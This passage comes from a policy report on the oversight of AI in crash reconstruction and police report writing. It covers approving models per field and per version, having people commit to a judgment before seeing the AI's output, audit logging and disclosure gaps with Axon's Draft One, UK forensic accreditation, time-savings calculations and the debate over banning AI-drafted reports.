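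The Federation also recommends introducing AI in phases, starting with reports where mistakes matter less, and gives traffic incidents as an example. That category is too broad, because some traffic incidents lead to manslaughter charges and Axon's customers have reported that its drafting tool does worse on crashes. A safer first phase would cover only crashes with no injuries and no suspected offence, and the agency would remove any report from the trial if charges became likely.

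Bharati and colleagues suggest that, in addition to accuracy, a pilot track the number of useful discrepancies the model finds, the number of false alarms staff have to deal with, and any change in coding time. They also suggest that agencies run a conventional method, such as keyword rules, on the same records. If the keyword rules do as well, the agency can use them and avoid most of the work of monitoring a language model.

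An agency should approve each model separately for each field. In Arkansas, each model's agreement with the official codes differed by 58 to 97 percentage points between its best and worst fields. Within a single field, the gap between the best and worst models was never more than about 44 points. An agency that buys the model with the highest average agreement and lets it fill every field would ignore the larger differences between fields.

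The approval should lapse when the model changes. Bharati and colleagues used consumer websites that showed only public model names, so they could not record which exact version produced their results. An agency needs a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of updates. It can then keep a set of test records, run the new version on them and compare each answer with the old version's. If 20 answers out of 500 change, a person can check those 20 in about an hour. This comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, so the agency also needs to check a fresh random sample from time to time.

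### Recording a human judgment first

Reviewers often accept wrong suggestions, and reading a false draft can alter what they remember. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, whose work the Federation describes, asked experienced police officers to correct reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text, and this was a research exercise, so trained officers at work might do better.

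The most direct protection is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In a prosecution, the reconstructionist would choose the recorder file or the video frames, and the software would time-stamp and lock that choice before showing the AI's. The reconstructionist could still change it, but would have to give a reason. An officer would write down the direction of each car, the point of impact and any skid marks before reading the AI's draft.

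For an insurance claim, a shorter version should be enough. Before reading the AI's summary, the adjuster looks at the photographs and records where each car was hit and a provisional range for the fault share, such as 30% to 45%. If the adjuster changes the estimate to 55% after reading the summary, the file will show the change. In statewide coding, only the people who audit the random sample need to work this way.

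The person responsible for a task should be able to do it without the AI. A data manager who knows the codebook can approve a field for a statewide database, but that knowledge doesn't qualify them to choose a recorder file for a manslaughter trial. The record should name the person responsible, because a lawyer or driver who sees only "reviewed by staff" won't know whom to question.

### Missing drafts and disabled safeguards

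A log must be available when someone needs it. An investigation published by the digital rights group EFF in July 2025 found that Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool, did not save its first draft or any later version. The officer pasted the text into the report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. If the final report contained a false statement, nobody could show whether the officer or the software had introduced it.

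Axon's product manager told police "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", explaining that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and their lawyers. The tool's logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. An auditor therefore couldn't measure how many errors officers were correcting. California law now requires police to keep the first draft, so police there could not lawfully use the software in the form EFF found.

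AI-assisted reports could be difficult to find. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida put a disclosure in every such report, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce a list. Police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to separate their AI-written reports from the rest when a journalist asked for them in August 2024. Axon, the vendor, first replied that it had no filter for such reports, then exported the data from its internal tracking.

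Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) reports that some departments have turned off tools that show which reports AI wrote. The finding comes from an investigation by the journalist Tekendra Parmar for Mother Jones, based on government documents. Safeguards can also fail because of software bugs. Axon told Frederick police about a bug that had let officers, on at least three occasions, bypass a feature meant to stop them from submitting drafts unread.

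In *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replies that its audit trail has always permanently recorded each use of Draft One, that reports carry a disclaimer by default, and that agencies can now export figures on how many drafts each user generates and submits. This answers part of the complaint, since an agency could now find out who uses the tool and how often, but a record of use still doesn't show which sentences the officer corrected.

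For crash work, the system should save the input, the prompt, the model version, each output and the final text. Nobody in the unit that uses the tool should be able to turn off this logging. Comparing the number of submitted drafts with the number of disclosures each month would expose many gaps. If the log shows 120 submitted drafts but only 90 reports carry a disclosure, someone needs to find the other 30.

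### Error reports and notice

Error reports should go to someone who can suspend the tool. In a consultation on its code, the UK's Forensic Science Regulator proposed that laboratories notify it of faulty work with the potential to harm an investigation, obstruct justice, attract public criticism or go against the public interest. Reporting errors caught before they do harm is useful because the same model may have made the same mistake, such as swapping a vehicle number, in other files. The agency can then find and check records that used the same version and field.

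Trivial errors belong in the log too. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, found an AI-assisted report that wrongly placed an officer at a scene. The Federation of American Scientists points out that if an officer testifies that such a report is accurate, defence lawyers can bring up the error for years, even in unrelated cases.

Notice should give people information they can act on. A driver should be told which facts the insurer relied on, such as "impact behind the left rear door", which of them AI extracted, and how to dispute them. A defendant's lawyer also needs the saved outputs. The Federation wants police reports to state what information went into the system, such as body-camera recordings or dispatch audio, and not only that AI was involved.

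An agency that uses AI to code crash data for statistics doesn't need to write to every driver. It should publish which fields AI coded and from what date, or researchers may mistake a change in coding for a change in crashes.

### Existing accreditation and forensic codes

In North America, reconstructionists can earn a voluntary credential from ACTAR, the Accreditation Commission for Traffic Accident Reconstruction. ACTAR's *A need for national standardization of training* describes a two-part exam and a code of conduct that candidates must sign before taking the exam. To stay accredited, reconstructionists need at least 80 units of continuing education every five years. ACTAR can also discipline members for misconduct.

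The credential helps identify a qualified person, but an accredited reconstructionist who adopts an untested model's answer risks losing the credential only if someone complains. The meaning of "qualified" is also disputed. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) accepts that courts may admit people with such credentials as experts, but argues that their training is not an engineering education and does not qualify them to perform engineering services.

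The UK regulates crash reconstruction methods as well as the people who use them, but only for part of the work. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets legal requirements for forensic work in criminal cases in England and Wales. The current version, in force since 2 October 2025, defines collision investigation but does not yet apply to it. The Code treats estimating speed from video as a separate activity and requires accreditation for it under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.

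In the invented crash, the Code's requirements would therefore apply to the speed estimated from the security camera but not to the speed estimated from the 30 m of skid marks. The Code defines this activity by the work done, so using an AI model to make the estimate would presumably not avoid the requirement. The laboratory would have to show that the method was valid and account for measurement uncertainty, and a model's bare answer of "about 83 km/h" does neither.

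The accreditation system has not kept up with the requirement. The Incident Examination Specialist Group is a committee that advises the Regulator. Its *Note of the meeting held on 24th March 2026* (2026) records that the UK's accreditation body had never accredited anyone for speed estimation and would have to treat the first applications as a development project. The group called speed estimation a major risk area.

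The Regulator intends to bring collision investigation into the next version of the Code. According to the minutes, a consultation is expected around the end of the 2026–27 financial year, and a draft is expected to reach Parliament in 2027. The minutes also record more than 350 practitioners outside the police, many of whom work alone. A sole practitioner could hardly revalidate a commercial AI model after every update, which is another reason for a public body to run shared tests.

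### How much time is left after checking

An AI tool saves staff time only if checking and correcting its output takes less time than doing the work by hand:

minutes saved = manual time − (AI time + review time + correction time)

The manual times in the table come from two studies. Lu and colleagues report that drawing a crash diagram by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes. In the recorder study by Xu and colleagues, two researchers took 4 hours 5 minutes and 4 hours 20 minutes to work through the 39 hard cases, an average of 6.47 minutes per case. Their slowest AI configuration took 44 seconds, or about 0.74 minutes. Neither study measured how long review or correction takes, so the table's times for those steps are assumptions.

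| Task | By hand | AI | Review | Average correction | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram painted by the model, redrawn by hand if wrong | 15 to 30 | 1 | 5 | 12.6 to 25.2 | −3.6 to −1.2 |
| Diagram drawn by software from checked fields | 15 to 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 to 23 |
| Hard recorder case, reviewer checks the AI's choice | 6.47 | 0.74 | 3 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| Hard recorder case, analyst decides first | 6.47 | 0.74 | 6.47 | 0 or more | −0.74 at best |

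The painted diagrams lose time because GPT-4o marked the exact point of impact correctly in only 16% of them. If an analyst has to redraw the other 84%, correction adds an average of 0.84 × 15 = 12.6 minutes per diagram, even at the low end of 15 minutes per drawing. With five minutes of review and one of AI time, the tool breaks even when 60% of 15-minute diagrams need redrawing, or 80% of 30-minute ones. A newer model might well do better. Having software draw the diagram from a list of fields helps more, because the analyst can fix a wrong code in a minute or two instead of starting again.

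Under the stricter safeguard, the analyst decides before seeing the AI's answer. In the recorder case, this leaves all the manual work in place, so the tool would not reduce an agency's staff hours. The AI can still act as a second reader. Across 39 hard cases, it would add about 29 minutes of computing, most of it unattended, plus the time to settle disagreements. In a prosecution, that added time would be well worth it if the second reading exposed the three errors each researcher made on average.

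Testing also takes time. Drawing 100 test diagrams by hand would take 25 to 50 hours. An agency that saves 8 to 23 minutes per diagram would need to produce roughly 130 to 190 live diagrams to recover that time. It can avoid most of this work if it already has reliable hand-drawn diagrams for comparison.

For statewide coding, whether a model saves staff time depends on how many reports the agency already checks. If the model flags 5% of 150,000 reports, reviewing them at three minutes each takes 375 hours, compared with 7,500 hours to check every report. But an agency that currently checks almost none would take on about 375 hours of extra work. The better data may justify that expense.

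### How far to let AI go

The diagram and recorder systems are intended as decision support. Xu and colleagues want their system to help non-specialists screen evidence and pick out ambiguous records, without replacing expert judgment. But non-specialists are the least able to recognise a wrong answer, so a tool for them needs a clear rule for when to call an expert.

Requiring a person to approve every output would make little sense for low-stakes coding. The official records already contain many omissions, and an agency that can read only a few thousand narratives will leave most of them uncorrected. In the Texas tests, a cheap specialised model identified some details reliably. Letting it fill in those fields automatically, in a separate column marked as AI-coded, would probably improve the data even with some errors. The model was unreliable on seat belts in the same tests, so automation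 isn't justified for the whole form.

Some prosecutors and civil liberties groups want to keep AI drafts out of police reports. After finding the report with the absent officer, King County prosecutors said in a September 2024 memo that they would reject any narrative written with AI assistance. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* attributes the memo to Chief Deputy Prosecutor Daniel Clark. The memo says the policy could change if the products become reliable. EFF goes further and says police should not use AI to write reports. The ACLU (2024) adds that speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black English and may do so with accents. A language model can then compound those mistakes, it says, when turning the transcript into a report.

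Supporters respond that reports written without AI have drawbacks too. *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief from the prosecutors' network Fair and Just Prosecution, summarises their argument and also sets out the risks. Supporters argue that officers often spend hours writing after an incident, which keeps them from other work and contributes to burnout, and that AI might reduce accidental omissions. The evidence for time savings is weak, since the one randomised trial found none. For prosecutions, the critics have the better argument about first drafts, because an officer's own account is hard to recover once the officer has read an AI draft.

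Their objections apply less directly to a tool that suggests which recorder file to examine, because an expert can open the file and check. A ban also needs enforcing, since some officers already use public chatbots on their own, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also reports that a judge said an immigration agent's use of ChatGPT might explain why the agent's reports were inaccurate. A department that rejects AI drafts should therefore explicitly prohibit public chatbots, because text pasted from one leaves no entry in the department's logs.
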